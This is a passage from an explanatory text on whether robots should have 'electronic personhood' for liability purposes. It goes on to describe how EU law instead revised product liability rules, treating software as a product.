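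Supporters can reply that companies too are artificial persons that limit their owners' liability. The signatories of the letter answered that a company has people behind it who represent and direct it. An electronic person would also need money, which in the warehouse would have to come from the three companies, and those companies could buy insurance without creating a new person.

Legal personhood wouldn't settle what the robots had intended. Tesco was a legal person in 1971, and the judges still had to decide whose carelessness counted as Tesco's. A court trying an electronic person would have to choose between the same approaches, and might ask what the robots' programmers knew.

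The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. A group of experts it had appointed concluded in 2019 that it was unnecessary, because the law could attribute the harm to existing people and companies. In October 2020, the Parliament itself took the same view in a resolution on liability for artificial intelligence. The European Union revised its rules on defective products instead. A 2024 directive treats software as a product and requires courts to consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning after release. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission also proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.
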